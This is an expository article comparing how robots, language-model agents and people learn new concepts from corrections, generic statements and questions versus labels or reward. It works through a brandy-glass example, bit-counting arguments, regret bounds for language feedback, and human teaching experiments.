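# Learning new concepts from verbal corrections and clarifying questions, compared with learning from labels or reward

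## Labels, rewards and sentences as ways of teaching a concept

In machine learning, a concept is a category or property that a learner must recognise or use, such as "brandy glass" or "polite email". Most systems learn concepts from labels or from reward. A label gives the correct category for one example, without a reason. A reward is a number that scores what the system did, often only as right or wrong. People also teach one another in conversation, by describing the new thing, correcting mistakes and answering questions about it. Arabshahi, Mazaitis and colleagues point out in *Conversational Learning* that computers rarely learn this way, and they expect that conversation could let ordinary users add new abilities to their phones.

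Researchers who study such learning often claim that an agent that can use corrections and explanations should need fewer examples or attempts than one that gets only labels or reward. This claim is hard to judge because researchers count different things as a "sample" and start their learners with very different amounts of knowledge.

### Teaching a robot "brandy glass"

*Interactive Acquisition of Fine-grained Visual Concepts by Exploiting Semantics of Generic Characterizations* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2023) describes a restaurant that buys a general-purpose robot to fetch glasses. The paper uses this example because brandy glasses and burgundy glasses look alike and a new robot has no concept of either. Both have wide bowls, but the brandy glass has a short stem. A waiter asks for a brandy glass and the robot brings a burgundy glass.

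Laird, Mohan and colleagues write in *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning* that a positive or negative reward is possibly the simplest thing a teacher can give. For example, after a robot delivers a glass to a table, a waiter might press a red button, which the robot records as a zero. The robot then has evidence that something went wrong, but the fault could be the glass, the table or the speed of delivery. To find out which, it has to try again and compare scores.

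To teach with a label, the waiter points at the glass and says "burgundy glass". This tells the robot the category of one object, but not what makes it a burgundy glass. The robot needs more labelled glasses of both types to learn that the difference is stem length rather than bowl size, reflections or the angle of view.

A verbal correction is a sentence in which the teacher, after a mistake, states what was wrong or what is true instead. A waiter who says "No, that stem is too long for a brandy glass" has picked out the feature that matters. Corrections without such content can be hard to interpret. *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2026) shows this with a robot that builds toy trucks. The teacher rejects a join between two parts that fit together. The reason might be that coloured parts of a dump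 truck must not be yellow, or that a dump truck must have a red chassis centre, and the rule might hold for all trucks or only for one type. Even if the teacher demonstrates the right part, several of these rules remain possible.

The waiter could also make a generic statement, which is a sentence about a whole category, such as "Brandy glasses have short stems." In logical form, for every object *x*, if *x* is a brandy glass, then *x* has a short stem. This covers glasses that the robot has never seen, but it does not imply that every glass with a short stem is a brandy glass. In ordinary speech, generic statements also allow exceptions.

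Finally, the robot can ask a clarifying question before or during a task to settle something it is unsure of. It can ask for an example ("Show me a brandy glass") or for a generic statement ("How are brandy glasses and burgundy glasses different?"). If the waiter answers the second question by saying that brandy glasses have short stems, the robot may conclude that burgundy glasses do not, because it asked for a difference.

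### What the learner brings to the lesson

All these messages help by ruling out concepts or rules the learner is considering, which together form its hypothesis space. Suppose the robot perceives only stems (short or long) and bowls (wide or narrow), and considers three rules for "brandy glass": a short stem, a wide bowl, or both together. A labelled brandy glass with a short stem and a wide bowl fits all three. A labelled burgundy glass with a long stem and a wide bowl eliminates the wide-bowl rule. The two remaining rules disagree only about glasses with a short stem and a narrow bowl, so seeing more ordinary brandy and burgundy glasses would not help the robot choose between them.

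The sentence "Brandy glasses have short stems" eliminates the wide-bowl rule even when no burgundy glass is on the table. "Any glass with a short stem is a brandy glass", if it were true, would eliminate every rule except the short-stem rule. Measuring these eliminations in bits puts different kinds of feedback on a common scale.

The sentence is useless, though, to a robot that cannot pick out a stem. Grounding a word means tying it to the things it applies to, in the world or in the agent's perception. The robot must have grounded "stem" and "short" before the waiter's sentence can help it ground "brandy glass". Those two words are part of its prior knowledge, which is everything the learner has before teaching starts, including its vocabulary, the attributes it can perceive and what it learned in pretraining (earlier training on general data). Learning from a label requires less prior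 knowledge, because the robot can store the picture with the new word attached and compare later glasses with it, even if it has no concept of stems.

### Words that nobody foresaw

Learning "brandy glass" differs from carrying out an instruction made of familiar words. If the waiter says "put the red cup on the tray" and the robot has grounded every word, it may still be unsure which cup the waiter means or how to grip it, but the right answer is already among the possibilities it can consider.

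When a word is unforeseen, the right label is not among those the program can choose from. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) distinguishes this from a milder problem, also called "unknown unknowns", in which a program confidently mislabels an example but already has the right label in its repertoire. More evidence can move such a program to the right label. But a robot whose only categories are "cup", "plate" and "wine glass" will never arrive at "brandy glass" by reweighing them.

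An agent that hears a new word has to enlarge its hypothesis space. *SECURE* (Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that adds a symbol for the word to its vocabulary and, if it has no evidence about the new concept, gives each object in view a probability of 0.5 of falling under it. The robot cannot assume that concepts exclude one another, since an object it already recognises as a wine glass may also be a brandy glass. The new concept adds to the possible states of the world, so the robot must also revise its plans. Rules raise a further difficulty, which Park and colleagues encountered with their toy trucks, because an agent cannot infer a rule about a kind of part if it does not know that the kind exists.

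Park and colleagues offer their method as a complement to pretrained models, for places where concepts appear and change often. A large vision-language model may well have seen "brandy glass" in its training data, but people in workplaces keep coining their own words.

### Four things a "sample" can be

Sample efficiency is how few examples, interactions or teacher messages a learner needs to reach a given performance. The term causes a good deal of confusion because researchers may count different things. One may count the examples the learner sees, such as pictures of glasses, while another counts the learner's attempts at the task or the teacher's effort in messages or minutes. The data the learner used before teaching began often goes uncounted.

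Three hypothetical robots end up equally good at fetching brandy glasses. The first learns from reward alone, and its score depends on whether guests keep the glass or send it back, so nobody has to do extra work to provide it. The second learns from photographs that the waiter labels. The third learns from a few labelled glasses and one generic statement, which it can use because its makers trained it to recognise the parts of objects. The figures are invented.

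| Robot learns from | Glasses seen | Attempts at the task | Teacher's effort | Earlier images with labelled parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 400 | 400 | none | 0 |
| Labels | 60 | 0 | 60 messages, 2 minutes | 0 |
| Labels and a generic statement | 5 | 5 | 6 messages, 3 minutes | 50,000 |

The robot that heard the generic statement needs to see far fewer glasses than the others. It also needs fewer messages than the label-trained robot, but it takes more of the waiter's time, because composing a helpful sentence takes longer than naming a glass. The reward-trained robot appears to do very badly, but it required no effort from the waiter. The robot that heard the generic statement needs by far the most data in total.

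That last comparison depends on how many words the restaurant wants to teach. The 50,000 images are needed only once, and knowledge of stems and bowls will apply to other glasses too. If an image costs as much as a labelled glass, and each new word saves 55 labelled glasses, the savings cover the cost of the images after a little over 900 words. A single restaurant will not teach that many, but a manufacturer that sells the same robot to a thousand restaurants might.

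Researchers choose what to measure according to what is scarce in their setting. Laird and colleagues stress that human time is valuable and that a teacher will not tolerate many repetitive exchanges. In *SECURE*, the burden of each question rises with the number of objects the user must point at and the number of descriptive words the user must resolve. The toy-truck experiments use cumulative regret, the running total of the robot's errors over a series of tasks. These measures are all reasonable, but a reduction in one does not convert into a reduction in another.

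### From the advice taker to interactive task learning

The idea of improving a program by telling it things is almost as old as artificial intelligence. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958) proposed an "advice taker" that would draw conclusions from sentences in a formal language. Learning programs at the time could change only in ways their programmers had anticipated. Arthur Samuel's checkers program adjusted the weights it gave to features of a position, but it could not discover an abstract principle of play. McCarthy knew of no way to express such abstractions except language, and concluded that a program able to learn something "must first be capable of being told it". In a progress report, McCarthy and Minsky described the advice taker as part of a wider effort to communicate with computers more effectively, along with a new programming language in which they planned to write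 it.

McCarthy also compared two ways of telling a machine something. Imperative sentences, which are the norm in programming, run faster and assume no previous knowledge in the machine. Declarative sentences, such as "brandy glasses have short stems", have logical consequences, depend less on the order in which they arrive and can use what the machine already knows. So even this early work linked ease of teaching to the learner's prior knowledge.

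Later work had to turn advice into specific actions, since advice such as "Be careful with brandy glasses" does not specify a grip force. *Advice-Taking and Knowledge Refinement*, a RAND publication, explains how a system can convert advice into behaviour it can carry out, then diagnose and repair the faults that appear when that behaviour goes wrong. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, brought advice to reinforcement learning, which learns from reward and usually needs a great deal of training. Good advice raised their learner's expected reward at whatever stage of training it arrived, and further training on reward then refined the advice. This finding is limited to good advice and concerns expected reward, not the number of training episodes saved.

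In 2017 John Laird and twelve co-authors set out the modern research programme in "Interactive task learning", named after the field in which an agent learns new tasks and concepts from a teacher while doing the job. Laird and colleagues later adopted a fuller definition from Mitchell and co-workers, in which an agent improves its performance on a task through experience that consists of sensing, acting and communicating with its world and, crucially, with other agents in it. The agent must learn something usable from each message straight away, since it cannot collect hundreds of examples first. Because its teacher is presumably well informed and well meaning, it can generalise boldly from a few sentences. Laird's own robot, Rosie, works this way and asks about any word it doesn't know.

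### The claim and two doubts

Some recent evidence supports the claim that verbal corrections, generic statements and answers to questions let a learner reach a given performance with fewer examples or interactions than labels or reward alone. Park and colleagues tested a truck-building robot on 30 series of 40 assembly tasks each, in a simulated world with 22 types of part and 6 types of truck. Some versions of the robot learned from demonstrations and the names of parts, and one could also use generic statements such as "dump trucks have a dumper". The version with generic statements adapted more efficiently, and names alone did not account for the gain. Language has also helped in reinforcement learning. Arabshahi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Goyal and co-workers in which agents with language-based rewards completed their task 60% more often, on average, than agents without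 language. This higher success rate does not translate directly into a number of samples saved.

The saving may be offset by the work needed to give the learner its prior knowledge. Laird and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers for colours and shapes may need many examples, and they place that training before task teaching. The robot that learned about glasses had a vision system trained on half of Visual Genome, a large collection of annotated images. Even the truck builder, which started with no concepts of trucks or their parts, received exact object outlines and positions from the simulator, along with a ready-made controller, a fixed visual system and a parser for English. All its versions shared this equipment, so unequal preparation cannot explain why generic statements worked better than names, but the shared equipment may still explain why the builder could use the statements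 at all.

The other doubt is that learners often fail to use what people tell them. In the glasses experiment, a learner that was told brandy glasses have short stems still classified most of them as burgundy glasses, until the researchers had it infer that burgundy glasses lack short stems. Similarly, one version of the truck builder could store the correction "use this instead of that" but could not generalise from it. If told to swap a blue cabin of one type for a red cabin of another, it would remember only to avoid that blue cabin on a dump truck whenever that red one was available.

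## How much one message can rule out: a formal comparison of reward, explanation and correction

Suppose the robot can recognise ten yes/no attributes of a glass, such as whether it has a short stem, a wide bowl or a handle. Suppose also that every concept it considers is a conjunction, meaning that the concept requires, forbids or ignores each attribute. There are then 3^10 = 59,049 possible concepts. "Brandy glass" might be the one that requires a short stem and a wide bowl and ignores the other eight attributes.

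One bit is the information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. When teaching starts, the robot needs about 15.85 bits (log₂ 59,049) to identify the concept. A yes/no answer supplies at most one bit on average. Fifteen answers can distinguish only 2^15 = 32,768 concepts, so the robot needs at least 16 to be sure of identifying the right one, however well it chooses its questions.

### Labels the robot asks for, labels a teacher picks and labels at random

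In practice 16 answers will rarely be enough. University slides titled *Computational Learning Theory* compare the best strategy to a game of twenty questions, in which the learner always picks an example that half of the remaining concepts include and half exclude. When no such example exists, the learner needs more questions. The robot has no such example at the start, because any glass fits only 2^10 = 1,024 of the 59,049 concepts. For each attribute, a fitting concept must either match the glass or ignore that attribute. If the robot holds up a glass and the waiter says "no", the robot can discard only those 1,024 concepts, a gain of about 0.025 bits. A "yes" would leave only those 1,024 and supply 5.85 bits, but if all concepts are equally likely, the chance of a "yes" is less than 2%.

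A waiter who picks the examples can avoid this slow start. The waiter first shows the robot a real brandy glass, which leaves 1,024 concepts, and then ten more glasses that each differ from it in one attribute. If a changed glass is still a brandy glass, the changed attribute is irrelevant; otherwise, the concept depends on it. Each of these ten labels supplies exactly one bit. Eleven labelled glasses are therefore enough, which matches the slides' figure of *n* + 1 examples for *n* attributes. The total is lower than 16 because the robot gets information from the waiter's choice of the first glass as well as from its label.

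Simple concepts need even fewer examples. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* cites a 1995 result by Goldman and Kearns that the best teacher needs min(*r* + 2, *n* + 1) examples, where *r* is the number of attributes that matter. A brandy glass is defined by two attributes, a short stem and a wide bowl, so the waiter needs four glasses: two brandy glasses that differ in every irrelevant attribute, one glass where only the stem is wrong and one where only the bowl is wrong. The waiter must also know which attributes the robot perceives and have such glasses available.

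Most training data does not come from so careful a teacher. If glasses arrive at random and somebody labels them, many labels repeat what the robot already knows, and the usual aim is a concept that is approximately right. A short argument gives the number of labels that is enough. Take a wrong concept that misclassifies more than a fraction ε of all glasses. It agrees with one random label with probability at most 1 − ε, and with *m* independent labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is no greater than e^(−ε*m*). If the hypothesis space H contains |H| concepts, the chance that any such bad concept survives is at most |H|e^(−ε*m*). Setting this equal to δ, the chance of failure one is willing to accept, gives

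*m* = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With 59,049 concepts, an error of at most 10% and 95% confidence, *m* is 10 × (10.99 + 3.00), or about 140 labels. Course notes also called *Computational Learning Theory* work through the same case and warn that the estimate may be far too high. The formula gives a number of labels that is enough, provided they contain no mistakes and the right concept is in H. Ten extra attributes would multiply the number of concepts by 59,049 but add only 110 labels.

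### The same lesson in a sentence

The waiter could instead say, "A brandy glass is any glass with a short stem and a wide bowl." If the robot can already recognise stems and bowls, this one message settles all ten attributes and supplies the full 15.85 bits.

A less complete sentence, such as "Brandy glasses have short stems", settles one attribute and leaves 3^9 = 19,683 concepts, a gain of 1.58 bits. This is much less information than the first example of a brandy glass provides. But the statement can show that an attribute is required, which no number of brandy glasses can do, since the next one might lack it. Two brandy glasses that differ in colour show that colour is irrelevant, but if every brandy glass in the restaurant has a short stem and no handle, the robot cannot tell from them which of these facts matters.

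Adding words helps even more with corrections. When the robot brings its first wrong glass, a bare "no" rules out 1,024 concepts, while "No, that stem is too long for a brandy glass" rules out 39,366, because the robot learns that the stem must be short.

These figures depend on the assumptions that all the concepts are equally likely at the start, that the waiter's words are clear and true, and that the robot does not have to learn its ten attributes.

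### Learning when the reward is hidden

Counting the concepts a message rules out works when the concepts form a fixed list and each sentence has an obvious meaning. Theorists have extended this method to particular formats, such as a label plus one distinguishing feature. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) aim to cover language feedback in general and compare it with reward.

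In their framework, an agent takes an action in each round and receives some text in response. The action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. The reward is used only to calculate the agent's regret, the total gap between the reward of the best action and the reward of the actions it took. A film recommender, for instance, might receive the message "I wanted something more recent" but not the number of stars the user would have given its suggestion.

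A hypothesis in this framework is a text that describes the situation in enough detail to determine the reward and feedback for every action. For the recommender, it could be a description of the user's tastes. The agent checks hypotheses with a hypothesis verifier, a function that takes an action, the feedback on it and a hypothesis, and returns a loss of zero if the hypothesis is consistent with the feedback and a positive loss if it is not. Xu and colleagues compare this to a unit test in programming, because a hypothesis can pass and still be false.

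In their example, a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The agent guesses heads and the feedback is "match". This could not happen if the probability were 0, so the verifier penalises that hypothesis but not 0.1 or 0.5. If the feedback also included a comment that the coin seems to favour tails, it would count against 0.5 as well. A single "match" or "miss" cannot do this, because a fair coin can produce either.

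The guarantees need three assumptions:

- The true hypothesis is among those the agent considers, and the agent can work out from any hypothesis how good each action would be.
- The agent has a hypothesis verifier.
- Feedback is unbiased, which means that no other hypothesis fits the feedback better, on average, than the true one.

The last assumption tolerates a teacher who sometimes misspeaks, or a verifier that sometimes misreads, as long as the errors are not biased in one direction. If they are, Xu and colleagues find that the regret bound gains a term that grows every round, in proportion to the square root of the error. The bound then no longer guarantees that the agent's average performance approaches the best possible, however long it learns. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which concerns the choice between language models, contains a related analysis in which one unit of informative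 language lowers the regret bound by one unit, and one unit of misleading language raises it by at most one.

How much an agent must explore depends on what Xu and colleagues call the transfer eluder dimension, which is small when feedback is rich. After an agent has tried several actions and read the feedback on them, another action could still surprise it if two hypotheses fit all that feedback but predict clearly different rewards for that action. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest series of actions in which each one could still surprise the agent, given the feedback on those before it.

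Let r_η(*a*) be the reward of action *a* under hypothesis η. When the feedback on an action comes from a rival hypothesis η′, the excess loss of η is its average loss minus the lowest average loss that any hypothesis achieves. An action *a* is ε-independent of earlier actions if there is a pair η, η′ for which the excess losses on the earlier actions add up to at most ε², but |r_η(*a*) − r_η′(*a*)| is greater than ε. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of the ones before it, at some common tolerance no smaller than ε. Russo and Van Roy introduced the ordinary eluder dimension in 2013 for agents that see their rewards. On the earlier actions, it compares the two hypotheses by their rewards, while the new measure uses the verifier's loss.

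### Four kinds of feedback on a hidden sequence

Xu and colleagues apply the measure to a mathematics problem whose solution has *L* steps, with *S* possible choices at each step. The agent submits a complete solution and earns a reward of 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. With *S* = 10 and *L* = 5, there are 100,000 possible solutions, or 16.6 bits, which is close to the size of the glass problem.

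| Feedback on each attempt | Order of growth | With *S* = 10, *L* = 5 | Most attempts a systematic guesser needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: whether all steps are right | *S*^*L* | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Explanation: which step is the first wrong one | *S* × *L* | 50 | 46 |
| Correction: what the first wrong step should have been | *L* | 5 | 6 |
| Demonstration: the full solution | constant | 1 | 2 |

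The formulas in the third column show how the transfer eluder dimension grows but omit constants, so they do not give exact numbers of attempts. For example, the proof for explanations gives a limit of *SL* + 1. The last column is a direct count of attempts, including the final, successful one.

With reward alone, a failed attempt rules out one of 100,000 possible solutions, so the agent has to try them one by one. An explanation lets the agent solve one step at a time. It varies the first step until the reported error moves to a later step, which takes at most nine wrong guesses, then does the same for the second step. A correction removes the guessing at each step, so the number of attempts no longer depends on how many options each step has.

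The differences are visible after one message. If the agent's first attempt goes wrong at the first step, learning where the error is leaves 90,000 possible solutions, a gain of only 0.15 bits, while learning the correct first step leaves 10,000, a gain of 3.3 bits.

The gap between reward and explanation is exponential in *L*, and the direct count confirms this for this problem. However, much of the gap comes from using an all-or-nothing score, which is about the least informative reward possible. If the agent instead received the number of correct steps before its first mistake, it would learn exactly as much as it does from the explanation. The comparison depends on how finely the feedback distinguishes between wrong answers, whether that feedback is a number or a sentence.

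### HELiX: eliminate, agree or explore

To show that an agent can actually exploit informative feedback, Xu and colleagues designed an algorithm called HELiX. It begins with all hypotheses and a random action. In each later round it does the following:

1. It adds up the verifier's losses on all feedback so far and keeps the hypotheses whose average loss is close to the lowest.
2. It looks for an action that is best under every hypothesis it has kept. If there is one, it takes that action.
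3. If there is none, it finds the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and takes the action that would earn it.

The last step is a standard way to explore. If the optimistic hypothesis is right, the agent earns a high reward, and if it is wrong, the feedback will probably help to eliminate it. The consensus check in the middle stops the agent from exploring needlessly. For example, if a user tells a recommender exactly which film to show and says nothing about the others, the agent has no reason to spend many rounds finding out how bad the others are.

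After *T* rounds, the regret of HELiX is at most of order *T*^(3/4), multiplied by the square root of the transfer eluder dimension and by a factor that grows slowly with the number of distinct hypotheses. Because *T*^(3/4) grows more slowly than *T*, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The decline may be slow, since halving the guaranteed average takes sixteen times as many rounds. Agents that see their rewards typically have regret of order √*T*, so halving their average takes only four times as many. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to their weak assumptions about the verifier, and they obtain the √*T* rate when the verifier's loss is a squared error.

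If words reduced the dimension only tenfold, the general guarantee for language would become weaker than the usual guarantee for reward after about 100 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The language learner might still do better in practice, because these guarantees are upper limits on regret. But the general theorem establishes a clear advantage only where words cut the dimension by a lot.

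Xu and colleagues tested a version of HELiX on two games with Claude-Sonnet-3.5 v2, a language model from 2024. A language model cannot list every hypothesis, so the program prompted it to write three hypotheses that fitted the feedback, each with an action. The model then scored every action under every hypothesis. If one action scored highest under all three, the program played it. Otherwise, it played the action with the highest single score.

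In Battleship, the agent had 20 turns to find and sink three ships on a grid. After each shot it learned whether it had hit a ship and which type, and it saw a map of earlier shots. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover the safe squares, using numbers that show how many mines are adjacent. A hidden score rewarded hits in Battleship and safe squares in Minesweeper. HELiX earned more reward in both games than a baseline in which the same model wrote one hypothesis and acted on it, with a large lead in Minesweeper. It also did better than a version without the consensus check. The researchers examined ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's candidates at about 96% of steps, which supports the assumption of unbiased feedback for that game.

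All the agents in these tests read the same feedback, and none learned from reward alone. The games therefore show that a more careful procedure gets more out of the same text, but they don't test the exponential saving over reward. HELiX saves turns in the game by using more computation on each one. It used 4.0 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) as the baseline in Battleship and 3.7 times as many in Minesweeper.

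### Naming a requirement instead of only contradicting a guess

HELiX treats each hypothesis as a complete description of the problem. The agent in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) instead builds its description one requirement at a time, which is closer to how the waiter's remarks about stems and bowls would add up. The user in that paper has *K* hidden requirements from a list of *H* candidates. The ten-attribute robot would have 20 candidates, since a concept can require each attribute to be present or absent, which is far fewer than its 59,049 complete concepts.

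Their algorithm, TRACE, picks a candidate, produces several actions that satisfy it and adopts it only if the user's feedback never contradicts it. One version picks candidates at random and uses feedback only for this check. The other also searches the feedback for a requirement that the user has named, and tests that one next. Up to logarithmic factors, the first version has to test about *H* candidates and the second about *K*/*p*, where *p* is the lowest probability that feedback contradicting a candidate also yields a missing requirement. For a concept with two requirements (*K* = 2), *H* = 20 and *p* = 0.5, the first version would need about 20 tests and the second about four.

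Li and colleagues measured the difference in Mastermind, a game in which the player must find a hidden code, here with three positions. With three possible colours and nine candidates, the version that only detected contradictions tested 9.1 candidates on average, and the version that used named requirements tested 3.9. With 20 colours and 60 candidates, the averages were 50.8 and 18.1, and the first version found the code in only 74% of games, compared with 99% for the second.

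Naming therefore cut the number of tests by a factor of between two and a little over four. The comparison keeps the algorithm and the game the same and changes only what the learner can take from the feedback, so it is better evidence for the value of explanations than the HELiX games. But the reduction was smaller than the formula might suggest. The code always had three positions, so *K* did not change, yet the second version needed more than four times as many tests with 60 candidates as with nine. Under *K*/*p*, the number of tests would grow like this only if naming became less reliable as colours were added.

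An agent that adopts its interpretation of verbal feedback without testing it can lose most of the benefit. In a film-recommendation task, Li and colleagues studied misunderstanding by replacing half of the requirements extracted from feedback with wrong ones. TRACE, which tests a requirement before adopting it, still succeeded in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for the best program that adopted requirements immediately. With no false requirements, TRACE succeeded in 90% of runs and the other program in 23%.

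### Where the guarantees stop

Xu and colleagues prove that learning from language is no harder than learning from reward, in the sense that the transfer eluder dimension is no larger than the ordinary one. The proof covers only feedback they call discriminative. Whenever two hypotheses predict different rewards for an action, the verifier must be able to tell them apart using the feedback on that action, by a margin that grows with the difference in reward. A waiter's feedback does not meet this condition if he says "thank you" whatever the robot brings, or comments only on how the robot holds the tray. If the text is completely uninformative, the transfer eluder dimension is infinite.

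The condition applies to the verifier as much as to the teacher. A waiter's sentence may contain everything the robot needs, but the guarantee does not apply if the robot's verifier cannot extract it. This matters in practice because language models often use feedback poorly. In the film task, language models that simply had the feedback in their prompts succeeded in at most 42% of runs within 20 attempts, while TRACE reached 73% with the same feedback.

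A high transfer eluder dimension also doesn't prove that a problem is hard. Suppose the feedback always states the best action, while the rewards of all other actions could be anything. The dimension is infinite because the agent can never determine those rewards, but the agent can still act optimally by following the feedback. HELiX solves this problem in one step because of its consensus check. Xu and colleagues leave open how to turn their measure into a lower bound on regret. Without such a bound, a difference in dimension between two kinds of feedback need not mean an equal difference in difficulty. Showing that learning from one takes longer requires a separate argument, such as the direct count for the hidden sequence.

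These results also require a hypothesis space that contains the truth, so they don't apply to an unforeseen word until the robot has enlarged that space.

For the study of concepts, the framework's most serious limit is that it measures success by the agent's actions. The demonstration ranks best in the table because it gives the agent the answer. An agent that copies the five steps has solved one mathematics problem but may not know how to solve the next. Xu and colleagues outline an extension to settings where the situation changes from round to round, but in the hidden-sequence example the problem never changes.

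TRACE has the same limit. Its *K*/*p* guarantee holds only if every wrong candidate conflicts with what the user wants, as "from the 1980s" conflicts with "from the 1990s". Brandy glasses violate this condition, because "has no handle" is compatible with a short stem and a wide bowl. A robot that wrongly adopted "has no handle" as a requirement would still fetch brandy glasses correctly. Its concept would be too narrow, but the error would appear only when somebody asked it whether a brandy glass could have a handle.

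The ranking in the table can change when the goal is to teach a concept. If the waiter points at the right glass, the robot can complete this delivery, but 1,024 concepts still fit what it has seen. If the waiter instead says that a brandy glass needs a short stem and a wide bowl, the robot still has to find one, but it can also recognise brandy glasses the restaurant buys later.

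## People teaching people: words against examples and demonstrations

Defining "brandy glass" in one sentence has its full advantage only when a waiter finds the right words and a robot understands them perfectly. Real people word things badly, forget and misunderstand each other, and psychologists have measured how much of the advantage remains when they teach one another.

### Fifty labelled creatures or a conversation

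Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, recruited 224 people online and paired them to learn about invented species of flowers, bugs, birds, fish and trees. In each pair, a teacher clicked through 50 pictures to find out which ones belonged to the species, then explained the species to a student in an open chat. The student could ask questions and decided when to stop. Both then sorted the same 50 new pictures without access to the chat.

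Each species followed a Boolean concept, which is a rule that combines yes/no features using "and", "or" and "not". The 50 concepts were of five types. The simplest depended on one feature, others joined features with "and" or with "or", and the most complicated mixed the two. Each pair played five rounds, each with a different type of concept.

The students had never seen a labelled example, yet they were only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers (95% interval 2.7 to 8.2). They also picked up their teachers' mistakes. Students disagreed with their own teachers about an average of 11.1 of the 50 test pictures, compared with 13.5 for other people who had taught the same concept and 19.9 for random partners.

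Learning from the chat took on average 57 seconds less than learning from the pictures. This comparison favours the chat, because teachers had to click on all 50 pictures even if they had already worked out the rule. The chat time also included only the seconds between starting to type a message and sending it, so it left out most of the time people spent reading and thinking.

The saving looks larger when counted in messages. The pairs sent 2,763 messages about the concepts, or between five and six for each concept taught, while each teacher saw 50 labels. But nobody tested how few labels would have been enough. The teacher also had to study the pictures before explaining the concept, so only the second learner and anyone taught after that benefit from the saving. The experiment also can't separate the value of explanations from the value of questions, because 1,012 of the messages were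 explanations that teachers volunteered and the other 1,751 were follow-ups in the dialogue.

About half of the messages about concepts were generic statements, such as "they have saber teeth", or sentences with quantifiers such as "some" and "all". Teachers mostly stated generalisations rather than describing each creature they had seen.

The concepts that lost the most in transmission were ones for which a few teachers didn't use the obvious word. Most people teaching these concepts used the words "wings" and "thorns", but one described bugs without wings as "like a worm", and another, explaining flowers with purple petals or thorns, wrote of "sharp edge branches and some tails". Chopra and colleagues could not tell whether these teachers were confused or the features were hard to describe.

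### How many examples a sentence replaces

In *How many observations is one generic worth?*, Tessler, Bridgers and Tenenbaum tried to find how many examples have the same effect as one generic statement. Adults imagined being on a new planet, where a scientist introduced unfamiliar things such as a bird called a "fep". Some participants read "Feps have white wings." Others saw between one and four white-winged feps, which the scientist either showed them deliberately or came across by accident. Everyone then estimated the chance that another fep would have white wings.

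When the scientist also named the feature of each example, the generic statement had about the same effect as two deliberate examples or three accidental ones. The message counts from the species experiment suggest that a statement can replace many more examples than this, but the task here was much easier. Participants had to judge how common one feature was, and the scientist had already picked out that feature, whereas someone who looks at 50 bugs has to discover which features matter.

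Part of a sentence's value comes from directing attention. Tessler and colleagues found that people generalised more strongly from examples when the scientist said "white wings" than when the scientist said only "look at this". Their exchange rate measures how strongly people believed a generalisation, not whether it was true. They expect the rate to change for broader categories such as mammals, for which a learner would need more, and more varied, examples.

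*Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation* reports six experiments on feedback, which offer a closer test of labels against verbal corrections. Feedback with an explanation generally led to better learning than feedback with the correct answer, which amounts to a label, and it also helped people more when they had to apply the concepts to new cases. The final test came immediately in two of the experiments and a week later in another.

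### Complicated rules survive better in words

Teachers can also demonstrate a task by performing it while the learner watches. Robots that learn by imitation depend on demonstrations. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared demonstration with language in a game that 416 people played in pairs. The learner had eight seconds to move around a screen and collect objects, each worth plus or minus one point. There were eight kinds of object, each blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. The teacher could see the values and, after each of the ten rounds, either sent the learner chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. At the end, the learner had to state the value of each kind of object.

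The researchers varied the complexity of the concept that determined the values. On a standard scale, a concept such as "pink objects are good" has a complexity of 1. One teacher's rule, "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", combines two features and has a complexity of 4. The hardest concepts involved all three features and had a complexity of 6.

Language worked better overall, and its lead grew with complexity. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). They coded language as +1 and demonstration as −1, and measured complexity from its average of 3.67. The coefficient was 0.38 for language, −0.29 for complexity and 0.11 for their interaction. The difference in log-odds between language and demonstration is therefore

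2 × (0.38 + 0.11 × (complexity − 3.67)).

With language, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high for the simplest concepts, 2.3 times as high for the intermediate ones and 3.6 times as high for the hardest. These ratios are fitted values converted from log-odds, and they are based on the assumption that the gap grows steadily with complexity.

Demonstrations fell behind because the learner had to infer the rule from them, whereas a sentence about filled pink shapes states it directly. A teacher who collects five objects shows which ones are worth having, but not whether their colour, shape or fill matters. If most of them happen to be triangles, the learner may conclude that triangles are good. Consistent with this account, learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on simpler concepts than those who read messages, although the effect was weak (*p* = 0.045).

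All pairs had ten rounds, so the experiment shows how much people learned from a fixed number of lessons, not how many lessons language saves. Moskvichev and colleagues varied the amount of teaching in *Teaching categories via examples and explanations* (2023). When teachers could produce as much material as they liked, words and examples were equally effective, and combining them worked best. When teachers could produce only a little, words were more reliable. The advantage of words may therefore depend on how much material teachers can produce.

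Words alone also work badly for teaching some physical skills. In *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* (Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius, 2018), people who received only spoken instruction did worse at making stone tools than people taught through gestures, with or without speech. The right way to strike a stone may be harder to put into words than the rules in the collecting game.

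### When the teacher cannot see what the learner sees

If words help because sentences carry abstractions, they should become much less useful when teachers cannot see the features that define a concept, while demonstrations should remain almost as useful. Sumers and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 568 people, using only the simple and intermediate concepts. In half of the conditions, teachers could see where the objects were and which ones were good, but not their colours, shapes or fills.

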